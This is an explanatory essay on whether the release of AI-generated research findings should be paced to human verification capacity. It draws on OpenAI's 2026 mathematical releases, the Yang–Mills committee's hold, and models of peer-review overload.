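# Should advanced AI pace the release of new findings to human verification capacity?

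## What pacing findings to human checking means

Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate at which new findings come out so that the people who check them can keep up. A finding here is anything that someone could publish or act on, such as a proof, an experimental result, a technical design or a newly discovered software flaw. Until recently few people saw a need for such a limit, because writing a paper took months and refereeing it took hours or days. AI systems have changed that ratio. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warned that machines were generating hypotheses so fast that they could hinder science unless reliable verification could scale too. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a set of case studies of work done with Google's Gemini models, predicts that once researchers can produce technical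 papers in a fraction of the usual time, the bottleneck of science will move entirely from having ideas to verifying them.

People disagree about whether anyone should slow the release of findings in response, and some of the disagreement comes from confusion about words. People often mean different kinds of checking by "verified", and those who want to "slow things down" often want to slow different things.

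### What "verified" can mean

In the narrowest sense, checking a finding means confirming that a proof is correct. A specialist can go through the argument line by line, or someone can formalize it, which means rewriting it in a language, most often Lean, in which a computer can check every step. The computer's check takes no judgement, but people still have to do the rewriting and make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the one the paper announced. This work can be slow. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, all mathematicians or physicists, and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to formalize their proofs as far as possible, but allows for cases where this would cause "unacceptable delays".

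A proof can be correct without anyone fully understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its proof runs over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can absorb. Mathematicians use it anyway. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, describes fuller understanding as the result of a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications that ideally ends in a textbook a student can read. Some ideas become everyday tools decades or centuries later. If this process counts as checking, it involves a whole field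 and its students, and nobody can say in advance when they will finish.

To check an experiment, someone has to get the result again as well as read the argument carefully. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, distinguish three degrees of getting the same result. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, robust if reasonable alternative analyses of those data also give it, and replicable if new data give it. To test replicability, they set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers between 2013 and 2020, and managed 50, from 23 papers. The process took 197 weeks on average, of which 90 were laboratory work. Much of the remaining time was spent designing protocols, because the original papers did not describe them fully enough, and getting them through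 review. In one case the team waited more than a year for the paperwork on a piece of DNA that the original authors had agreed to share, and eventually made it themselves.

Even the easiest of the three degrees can be carried out at different depths. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data. The journal had already published all of these articles, so passing peer review did not establish that an article could be reproduced. The problem is not limited to one journal. *Reproducibility isn't everything* (Hochstrasser, 2026) describes a seven-year project in which only half of the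 studies in the social sciences held up.

The last meaning of human checking is official review. A drug agency's assessors judge whether the evidence justifies letting people take a medicine, for which illness and at what risk. They may accept every study in the file as sound and still refuse the drug because its harms outweigh its benefits. Their work grows with the length of the file and the number of trials and intended uses. The trials usually run for years before the assessors open the file.

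These four kinds of checking need different people, who cannot easily replace each other. A number theorist with a free week can't use it to check a mouse experiment. "Human verification capacity", the amount of checking that qualified people can do in a given period, is therefore many separate capacities, and a field may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

### Where a limit can sit, and what kind of limit it is

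Pacing findings to human checking can mean limiting how fast people or machines produce them, how soon they become public, or how soon anyone acts on them. The distinction matters because a group can want to slow one stage and not another, as AGMAI's recommendations show. The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers cannot use, which would limit production. If the companies continue anyway, it wants significant results released "as soon as possible", which is close to the opposite of a limit on release.

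Drug approval is a familiar limit on action. A company may publish its trial results at any time, but it may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. When nothing similar separates publication from use, the timing of release matters much more. Naito (2026) recalls in *Flow-by-Flow* that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a major trial because of a paper, later retracted, whose data nobody could verify. The failure could be placed at release, because the paper should not have been published in that state, or at action, because the organization acted before anyone had confirmed the data. But it is hard to fault pausing a trial on a safety warning, which suggests that limits on action are not enough on their own.

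Pacing also differs from filtering and withholding. Pacing limits how many findings are released in a given period, whatever they contain. Filtering selects findings by quality, and withholding keeps one particular finding unpublished, for a time or for good. arXiv, where many mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has adopted both a filter and a pacing rule. The filter came in October 2025, when its computer science category began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before posting, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) recounts. A year later arXiv added the pacing rule, a cap on the number of papers each person may submit, which Boboris (2026) calls a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Security researchers withhold findings when they discover a hole in widely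 used software. They tell those who can repair it and publish the details after an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay would make sense even if reviewers had unlimited time, because the danger is what an attacker could do with the finding.

Filtering out weak papers requires judging them, which Naito describes as a dilemma. If people judge which submissions deserve review, they use up the hours the filter was meant to save, and if an AI system does it, the filter inherits that system's mistakes. A pacing rule avoids the dilemma because it limits the number of submissions without judging their content, but it therefore delays an excellent paper as long as a poor one. The limit probably still does some sorting by quality, since an author allowed only a few submissions will presumably send the best work first.

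### The arithmetic of checking

Naito gives the problem a compact form. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available in that period. People can properly check everything only if

V × L ≤ C.

The coverage ratio, C / (V × L), is the share of the needed work that reviewers can do. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about how institutions behave, so it doesn't support precise predictions, but it is hard to dispute as bookkeeping.

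Suppose a field produces 100 papers a month, each paper takes 6 hours to review, and the field's reviewers have 500 hours a month in total. Reviewing all the papers would take 600 hours, so the reviewers can cover 83 per cent of them, and the backlog grows each month by 100 hours of work, or about 17 papers. After a year, 200 papers are waiting, and clearing them would take the reviewers 2.4 months if nothing new arrived.

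If V doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, the papers need 1,200 hours of review a month, coverage drops to 42 per cent, and the backlog grows by 700 hours a month, or about 117 papers. After a year the backlog is 1,400 papers, which would take nearly 17 months to review. Doubling output makes the backlog grow seven times as fast because the reviewers were already at their limit, so every additional paper is added to the backlog.

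If papers must be reviewed before release, the backlog delays good results along with bad ones. If they are released without waiting for review, the backlog consists of public findings that nobody has checked. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious error, and a full review always catches it (a generous assumption). At 100 papers a month, between one and two papers with serious errors would be released unchecked each month. At 200 papers a month, nearly twelve would be.

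The field can restore the balance by changing any of the three quantities. It can admit only 83 papers a month, raise reviewer time to 1,200 hours in the doubled case, or cut the time per paper to two and a half hours. Cutting the time per paper is harmless if better tools save the time, but harmful if reviewers simply read less. For example, Naito cites research in which patent examiners, after promotions that cut their hours per application, searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones on average.

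Anything built on this formula has to allow for variation in both L and C. L depends on what "verified" means as well as on the paper. A formalized proof may need only modest human time to count as correct but a great deal to count as understood, so the same stream of proofs can satisfy the constraint under one meaning and break it under the other. Naito leaves machine-checkable findings out of the analysis. C can also change with the volume of papers. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, a theoretical model of peer review, Achim (2026) assumes that reviewers volunteer more time when they expect that time to establish more of scientific value. Once papers become easy enough to produce, weaker work takes up more of the reviewers' attention and an hour of reviewing yields less. Reviewers may then offer fewer hours, so capacity can shrink as volume rises. Achim derives this from assumptions and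 does not measure it, but the mechanism is plausible because reviewers already turn down dull requests.

### How findings reached the public before AI

Before AI could draft papers, a finding usually faced one of three checks. Journal review was the most demanding for ordinary research. An editor sent the manuscript to a few experts, who generally worked unpaid, and decided on their advice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) cites a 2016 figure that the median time from submission to publication had reached 100 to 160 days at major journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Preprints, papers made public before peer review, received a much lighter inspection. Volunteer moderators at arXiv also limited the occasional person who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly produce, so a loose kind of pacing already existed. Regulators came later, checking published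 results before they were used on patients.

All three depended on an unplanned limit. Writing a paper or a patent application took so much effort that, as Naito observes, volume seldom exceeded what the reviewing institutions could handle. Offices and journals could therefore promise to process everything promptly without ever deciding that they should. The effort also helped with filtering. According to Achim, an ambitious paper takes a weaker researcher more effort to imitate, so editors can treat ambition as a sign of quality, but that signal weakens as papers become easier to produce. Achim points to evidence that the signal has already reversed in one respect, since more sophisticated prose goes with a higher chance of publication in human-written manuscripts but a lower chance in those written with the help of language models.

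Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap restores by policy a limit that AI had lifted, and bases it on the hours arXiv's volunteers have, so that human capacity decides how much science enters the record. The objection has some force, because the old limit was an accident, and its having existed is a poor reason to bring it back. But journals and repositories developed under that limit, and most never built another way to keep V × L near C. There are five positions on what should replace it.

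1. Institutions should limit release, or entry into review, to the number of findings that people can check properly, which is the principle behind Naito's proposal.
2. Those who hold findings should release them promptly and state how far the checking has gone, as AGMAI recommends for mathematical results that AI companies have already produced.
3. Output should run on while checking expands to meet it, largely through AI that audits research by such means as re-running its code, the course that *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defends.
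4. AI companies should slow production itself until people understand the results, a view that draws on the Fields medallists' declaration.
5. Only findings that could do serious harm should wait, and the rest should come out without delay.

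## How OpenAI held back and then released hundreds of mathematical results

The clearest real case so far is OpenAI's handling of its mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. Twice the company announced that an AI system had settled important open problems about two weeks before other mathematicians could read the proofs. Outsiders have since examined some of the proofs in public, so we can now ask what the delay achieved.

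In early September, OpenAI was already assigning teams of AI agents to famous problems. It reported that its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first agent started, and that formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. A rival team had worked on the same problem, and a dispute over priority followed. On 21 September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems and that it was discussing how to inform the field.

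AGMAI came out of those discussions. OpenAI had approached some of the group's future members about setting up an external advisory board. They preferred an independent group, OpenAI agreed, and they invited the others to join. The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on coordinating the release, and they asked mathematicians at large to send in their views as soon as possible.

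### What came out on 6 October

OpenAI published the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, fifteen days after the September announcement. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and was still looking for a repository run by the mathematical community. It promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. It also said it would keep testing internal models on mathematics, which AGMAI had asked companies to stop doing.

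Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The table gives their figures, with the numbers of problems calculated from their percentages.

| Item | Figure on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | 63 per cent (about 234) |
| Problems solved in special cases | 27 per cent (about 100) |
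| Papers | 722 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42 per cent (about 156) |
| Proofs published with their prompts | 10 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

Reports of about 370 results and reports of more than 700 papers describe the same release, because there are almost two papers for every problem. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* also gives 722 papers. Some accounts give 719, probably by subtracting one paper for each of the three withdrawn proofs.

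The 42 per cent is most likely a share of the 372 problems, since Leech and colleagues give their other percentages that way. That would mean about 156 problems had a complete formal proof and 216 did not. If they meant a share of the papers, about 303 papers had one. Either way, more than half of the release had no complete machine check on the day it came out. OpenAI said only that it was sharing formalizations of "many" of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

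The model produced a result for about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted, and a full solution for about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent, though even the lower figure is remarkable. By OpenAI's account, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at between 100 and 1,000 dollars, and it would be hard to hire a specialist to referee a long proof for that amount.

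The papers varied greatly in how much checking they needed, as two of the best-known results show. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that there are none with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

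Few people will read the 199 pages closely, but most can trust the theorem without doing so because OpenAI formalized the proof in Lean. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A number theorist can confirm in minutes that it states the right theorem, and someone has already independently repeated the computer's check of the proof.

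The other result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The paper is much shorter, at 62 pages, but its proof depends on two new results from other papers in the same release, so a referee would have to accept those two papers as well. Nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October.

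### The first errors and the first reactions

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. These 17 corrections affected about 2.4 per cent of the 722 papers, if each concerned a single paper. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for research mathematics, which seems fair. But the figure is a minimum, because specialists could not have read most of the papers in four days. No one had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the papers' theorems, so even the 42 per cent still needed some human attention.

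Many mathematicians were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem on the zeta function "a very strong intermediate result" and said no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

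The same newspaper report describes a divided field, in which others were alarmed. They worried about peer review, the culture of research and, above all, graduate students, who are training for work that a machine had just done in bulk. Palazzolo compared the mood to the anxiety that software engineers had felt for months. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had never asked for the work. Very little of this was about timing, since the graduate students would have had much the same reason to worry if OpenAI had spread the same papers over a year.

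### The Yang–Mills proof

Timing became the main dispute three weeks later, when OpenAI announced three more discoveries on 26 October, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. The company had asked outside scientists to act as "shepherds", each organizing a group to study one of the results, and it chose a different release strategy for each result on their advice.

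The physics result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. Physicists routinely calculate with the theory, but nobody had shown that its quantum version exists as a fully defined mathematical object in four dimensions, a task that is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, OpenAI's material treated the existence of Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of broader work on quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, and on ways of completing the Standard Model of particle physics.

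OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee decided to check the material before letting anyone else see it.

AGMAI objected almost at once. On 27 October the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its request for immediate release. AGMAI expressed great respect for the scientists whom OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but held that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said that it was delaying release until the Lean formalization was complete. The company now said the formalization was complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The quoted passage does not name the result, but the circumstances fit Yang–Mills, with a finished proof held by a few invited scientists one day after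 the announcement. Jaffe, on the committee, and Witten, in AGMAI, had together written the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Millennium Prize.

The committee kept the proof for another two weeks. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They hoped to release it the following week and promised a full day's notice. By then mathematicians were pressing them, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The 1,147 pages of written material were to be released later than the proof. The committee announced the release on 9 November, and the proof appeared on GitHub the next day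 with a part missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The rest followed on 25 November.

The Lean proof therefore became public fifteen days after the announcement, and the remaining material after thirty. OpenAI had already held the result while it finished the formalization, so the full delay was longer, though it is unclear by how much.

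On 25 November the committee explained that OpenAI had approached it with an important claim that its members had neither expected nor asked for, and that they thought it their duty to check such a claim before passing it on, whoever had made it. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The check also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests.

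Douglas and colleagues concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so that it can come out with an account of what it does and does not establish. They noted that arXiv already holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But they decided that a group that applies a delay policy should not set it. Physicists had not yet discussed the question openly, and the committee would delay nothing until they did. It published everything it still had, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

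The committee thought its hold had been useful but gave it up on principle, because five people chosen by a company had no mandate to decide when everyone else could read a proof.

### Whether the waiting produced better-checked papers

There is little sign that the fifteen-day hold led to better checking of the October release. OpenAI spent at least part of that time consulting AGMAI about how to publish, and it may have spent much of the rest producing more results, since "more than 100" problems in September had become 372 by October. The paper on the zeta function is dated 30 September, and the one on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated 6 October, the day of the release. One of the two results that the second paper depends on is dated 7 October. These may be revision dates, but outsiders would still have had almost no time to check the final text. No comparable batch came out without a hold,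 so nobody can say whether the error rate would have been higher without one.

The Yang–Mills hold improved what came out. The committee found a flaw that Lean could not have caught, and readers received the proof after experts had tested its formal statement. The review took five leading physicists about two weeks. If each spent ten working days on it, which is a guess, one formal proof required 50 days of expert time. If the average problem in the October release needed a tenth as much, checking all 372 would take 1,860 days, or about eight years of one person's work. A hold like this suits a few exceptional results but could not have covered the October release in a reasonable time.

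The same kind of checking also took place when OpenAI did not hold a result back. The computer science result of 26 October was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, roughly, the time an algorithm needs to decide whether a logical formula can be made true must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and because the paper was public, anyone could examine it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the version attaining the main theorem's bound starts to do more than try every possibility only when the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is just exhaustive search. OpenAI's paper did not mention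 this limit. Szeider also compared the Lean statement with the intended theorem and found it correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

This is very close to what the committee did for Yang–Mills, except that people could read the paper before they had Szeider's caveats. It is hard to see whom that hurt. On 7 November the news article *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) stated in its headline that the result was awaiting expert judgment, and explained that it would not make computers faster. Clearly labelling the result as unverified achieved much of what holding it back would have, at least in a field where nobody acts on a new theorem right away.

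### What the waiting cost other researchers

Nobody has measured the harm done by holding the results back, but there are signs of who was affected. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues could already cite a follow-up to the theorem on the zeta function, so at least some researchers were ready to use it as soon as they could read it. Many theorems in computer science assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the people who proved them had good reason to want to know quickly that it was false. Anthropic also announced a disproof, so if OpenAI had held its own back for long, it might have achieved little except to change whose paper came out first.

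Yang–Mills shows the problem of unequal access most clearly. The committee offered to review other people's work on the four-dimensional theory and received several submissions. Those authors could publish whenever they liked, but until 10 November only the five committee members who had offered to review their work could compare it with OpenAI's constructions. There is no suggestion that the five misused their position, but AGMAI's complaint about access was essentially that authors in this situation had to take a good deal on trust.

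The length of the delay probably mattered less than knowing that a solution existed and being unable to read it. Two weeks is short for someone who has spent years on a problem, but during that time they have little reason to carry on and nothing yet to build on.

### Whether one large batch made checking harder

Publishing 722 papers on one day made the backlog visible and, in some ways, made the checking easier to share out, without increasing the total amount needed. The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, so specialists in different areas could start checking at the same time. OpenAI also kept a public history of withdrawals and repairs, so readers could see which proofs had already failed. If it had released ten problems a week, the last would have come out in late June 2027, and specialists in some areas would have waited months for papers to check.

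Releasing the papers together did make checking harder where they depend on one another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two others in the release, and four more papers cite the theorem on the zeta function. An error in a supporting paper could invalidate work that another referee has spent weeks approving. OpenAI could have avoided some of this by publishing the supporting papers first, or, without delaying any papers, by listing which proofs rely on which.

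## The case for limiting release to what people can check

OpenAI's October release was a single batch, which mathematicians can eventually work through, even if it takes years. The case for limits is much stronger when output keeps growing. The usual responses to an overloaded review system are to hire more reviewers, train them better and give them better tools. Naito argues that these only postpone the overload if the work grows by a percentage every year and the number of reviewers does not.

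### Why hiring reviewers only postpones the overload

Let W be the total reviewing work in a period, V × L in the earlier notation, and suppose it grows at a compound rate g. Suppose also that capacity grows by the same amount each year, a fraction a of its starting level. After t years the work is W₀(1 + g)^t and capacity is C₀(1 + at). If s is the ratio of capacity to work at the start, the work catches up with capacity when

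(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

Naito proves that for any positive g and any s above 1, the work passes capacity exactly once. Capacity may pull ahead at first if the institution hires quickly, but it gains the same number of hours every year, while the yearly increase in work keeps growing. Eventually the work gains more each year than capacity does, so it overtakes capacity and stays ahead.

If capacity is fixed, t = ln s / ln(1 + g). Suppose a field's reviewers have 20 per cent more time than they need, and its work grows by 30 per cent a year. The work passes capacity after ln 1.2 / ln 1.3, or about 0.7 years. Growth of 30 per cent is high but plausible, since Naito reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv in the first eight months of 2026 were 33.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. The table applies the formula to this field.

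| Change made at the start | Years until work exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 |
| Add 10 per cent of the original capacity every year | 1.1 |
| Halve the growth rate to 15 per cent | 1.3 |
| Double capacity | 3.3 |
| Double capacity and halve the growth rate | 6.3 |
| Cut the work permanently by 95 per cent | 12.1 |
| Stop the work from growing | never |

Work that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in 2.6 years, so each doubling of the number of reviewers gives the field only another 2.6 years. To last ten years by hiring alone, the field would need about eleven and a half times as many reviewers as it started with.

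Naito's preference for slowing growth is consistent with the table, where halving the growth rate gains only seven months because this field has almost no time left. Slower growth multiplies the remaining time, here by about 1.9, so it gains more for a field with more slack. It also makes every later round of hiring last longer, since a doubling of capacity lasts five years at 15 per cent growth. For a field already close to its limit, the only change of this kind that helps much is to stop growth, or nearly so. A cap on the number of submissions stops growth in V, although L can still rise if people put more into each submission.

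For hiring to keep up, the number of reviewers would also have to grow by 30 per cent a year for as long as the amount of work did. That is hard to imagine, because it takes years to train a patent examiner or a competent referee.

### Why overload is hard to notice

An overloaded institution may not notice that more errors are getting through, because it only knows about the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain serious errors and reviewers catch eight. If the number of papers doubles and the error rate stays the same, 20 will contain serious errors. If reviewers have less time for each paper and catch only 40 per cent of the flawed ones, they will still catch eight, but the number they miss will rise from two to 12.

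More accurate AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful mistakes. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

Naito also answers the complaint that a limit denies people access to review. Once there is more work than reviewers can do, some submissions will go without proper review whatever the institution decides. Without a limit, reviewers skim or rely on an author's reputation and employer, which is hardest on unknown authors. An institution that sets a limit has to say openly who waits and on what terms, so people can challenge the rule. Hospitals similarly accept everyone but do not treat everyone at once. This argument is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it does not depend on a forecast of growth and applies to any institution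 that is already overloaded.

### How cheap papers make good ones harder to find

Achim reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion without assuming that the number of papers increases. In this model, each researcher submits one project, and the problem is that as projects become easier to produce, the editor becomes less able to tell strong work from weak.

Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, roughly how ambitious it is. A more ambitious paper takes more effort to produce and usually more time to check. The editor announces in advance how deep a review each level of scope will receive, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the available reviewer time. An hour of review establishes more when the work is strong, so the editor would like to give strong researchers the deeper reviews.

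Weak researchers would also like those reviews, and they can get them by submitting something that looks just as ambitious. They refrain only if

gain from the better review ≤ extra cost of producing the more ambitious paper.

Suppose imitation gains a weak researcher 10 units but takes 12 units of extra effort, so it isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts that effort to 3 units, imitation becomes worthwhile.

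The editor can respond by demanding still more ambitious papers. If cost rises in proportion to the extra work, the editor must demand more than three times as much extra work before imitation is no longer worthwhile, and reviewers must check all of it. Achim proves that, as production gets cheaper, preserving a fixed gain of this kind eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

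Reviewers could instead reduce the incentive to make weak papers look strong by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. But they would then spend more of their time on papers where review establishes less.

Once papers are easy enough to produce, making them easier still can leave the knowledge verified with a given amount of reviewer time level or reduce it, but cannot increase it, even if the editor combines these responses perfectly. At that point, the only temptation that still constrains the editor is that of weak researchers to imitate strong ones. Any rules that resist imitation when papers are very easy to produce would also have resisted it when they were slightly harder to produce. The editor could therefore have used those rules earlier and verified just as much, or found better ones.

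Reviewers then offer fewer hours because each hour achieves less, which further reduces what the editor can verify. The size of this effect depends on how much reviewers' time matters. If 1 per cent more of it would yield 0.5 per cent more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the reduction in hours makes a small initial loss about a third larger.

The decline levels off if the editor stops distinguishing between researchers and treats all papers alike, because making papers easier to produce then has no further effect. Under other assumptions about which papers are quickest to check, the decline continues indefinitely. Achim does not estimate how easy papers must be to produce before the decline begins, so the model doesn't show that science has reached that point.

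### How poor review attracts more submissions

Authors also respond to the quality of review. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models a field with one elite journal, which has room for a fixed share of papers, and a large journal that takes the rest. Authors know roughly how good their papers are, and they try the elite journal if their chance of acceptance is at least c/v, where c is the cost of submitting, including the delay after a rejection, and v is the reward for getting in. If the reward is five times the cost, they submit when their chance is at least one in five, and halving the cost lowers that threshold to one in ten.

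When submitting a paper gets easier, more authors submit. Editors must give their best reviewers more work or use less suitable ones, and either makes reviews less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of being accepted, so authors who would have held them back submit them too. This adds to reviewers' load and makes reviews even less accurate.

The feedback also slows recovery from a one-off surge. Reviews stay inaccurate for a while, which keeps submissions above normal even after the original cause has gone. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this may explain why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have lasted so long.

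The paper does not propose a cap, but its model gives two reasons to consider one. First, a cap would reduce reviewers' workload and make their judgements more accurate, so fewer authors would find it worth submitting weak papers. Some of the demand for review would therefore disappear rather than be delayed. Second, journals may not solve the problem separately. A journal with its own reviewers has good reason to reject weak papers without review, but journals that share reviewers each get the full benefit of requesting a review and bear only part of the added workload. They will probably send out too many papers for review unless they agree on a common limit.

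More submissions can also help readers. If authors judge their own work poorly and referees judge it well, a journal publishes better papers when more people submit. A cap on submissions would then keep out some good papers that their authors had underrated.

A limit is more urgent if the feedback can run away. In *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, Liu and Tan (2026) extend the model to AI and find that this can happen. In their baseline, 53 per cent of potential authors submit. When they cut the cost of submitting from 0.20 to 0.08, with small changes to capacity and accuracy, almost everyone submits, and the average quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1. The collapse is sudden. Doubling reviewer capacity does not reverse it, but making reviews much more accurate does, so Liu and Tan want AI to help with reviewing.

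In *Will anyone review this paper?*, an earlier version of their article, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) accepted that everyone might end up submitting everything but thought it unlikely under reasonable settings. Neither pair fitted its model to data on actual submissions, so the disagreement remains open. It matters a good deal for limits on release, because a temporary cap brings temporary relief if the review system recovers by itself, but could be worth far more than the delay it causes if it prevents a lasting collapse.

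### When decades of discovery arrive in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) raise a broader worry that governments and societies may not be able to respond to discoveries in time. They estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, while that of human researchers is growing about 4 per cent a year. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once its research effort is similar in size to that of humans.

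MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. History would run the same course faster if everything sped up equally, but people cannot think ten times faster, and elections and treaty negotiations would keep roughly their old timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

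If the forecast is right, better verification would not stop regulatory lag from growing. Even if reviewers confirmed every finding on the day it appeared, legislators would still need time to understand a new weapon or medical technology and decide what to do about it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend preparing for faster progress, not slowing everything down, and they explicitly do not argue that faster progress would be worse than the usual kind. They want people to build AI tools for forecasting and group decisions, let civil servants use the best models, start designing institutions for new problems early, and stop any small group from gaining extreme power. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

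They do think delay can be justified where a decision would be hard to reverse. Countries could agree, for example, not to send probes to settle other star systems until people have had time, with AI's help, to work out how to govern such settlement. This would delay a particular action, but the research behind it could still come out as fast as it was produced.

### Where the argument applies

Naito limits the argument to cases where errors can do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organization is accountable for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent examination, court filings and much of peer review qualify. OpenAI's October release barely qualifies, if at all, because a computer could check many of the proofs, a false theorem would harm few people, and all the papers came from one company.

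This exclusion may become more important over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and less in drug development, where experiments are slow. Some of the fastest growth in findings would therefore come in fields where machine checking is most practical and Naito's argument is weakest. His argument remains strong for a computational biology paper that AI can draft in an afternoon but that takes a laboratory months to test.

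Even within its scope, the argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured. For example, Naito has no direct evidence that the work per submission is rising. The most important assumption is that checking capacity grows by only a fixed amount each year. This is reasonable when trained people do the checking, but if AI could do much of it reliably, capacity might compound too, and the overload would no longer be inevitable.

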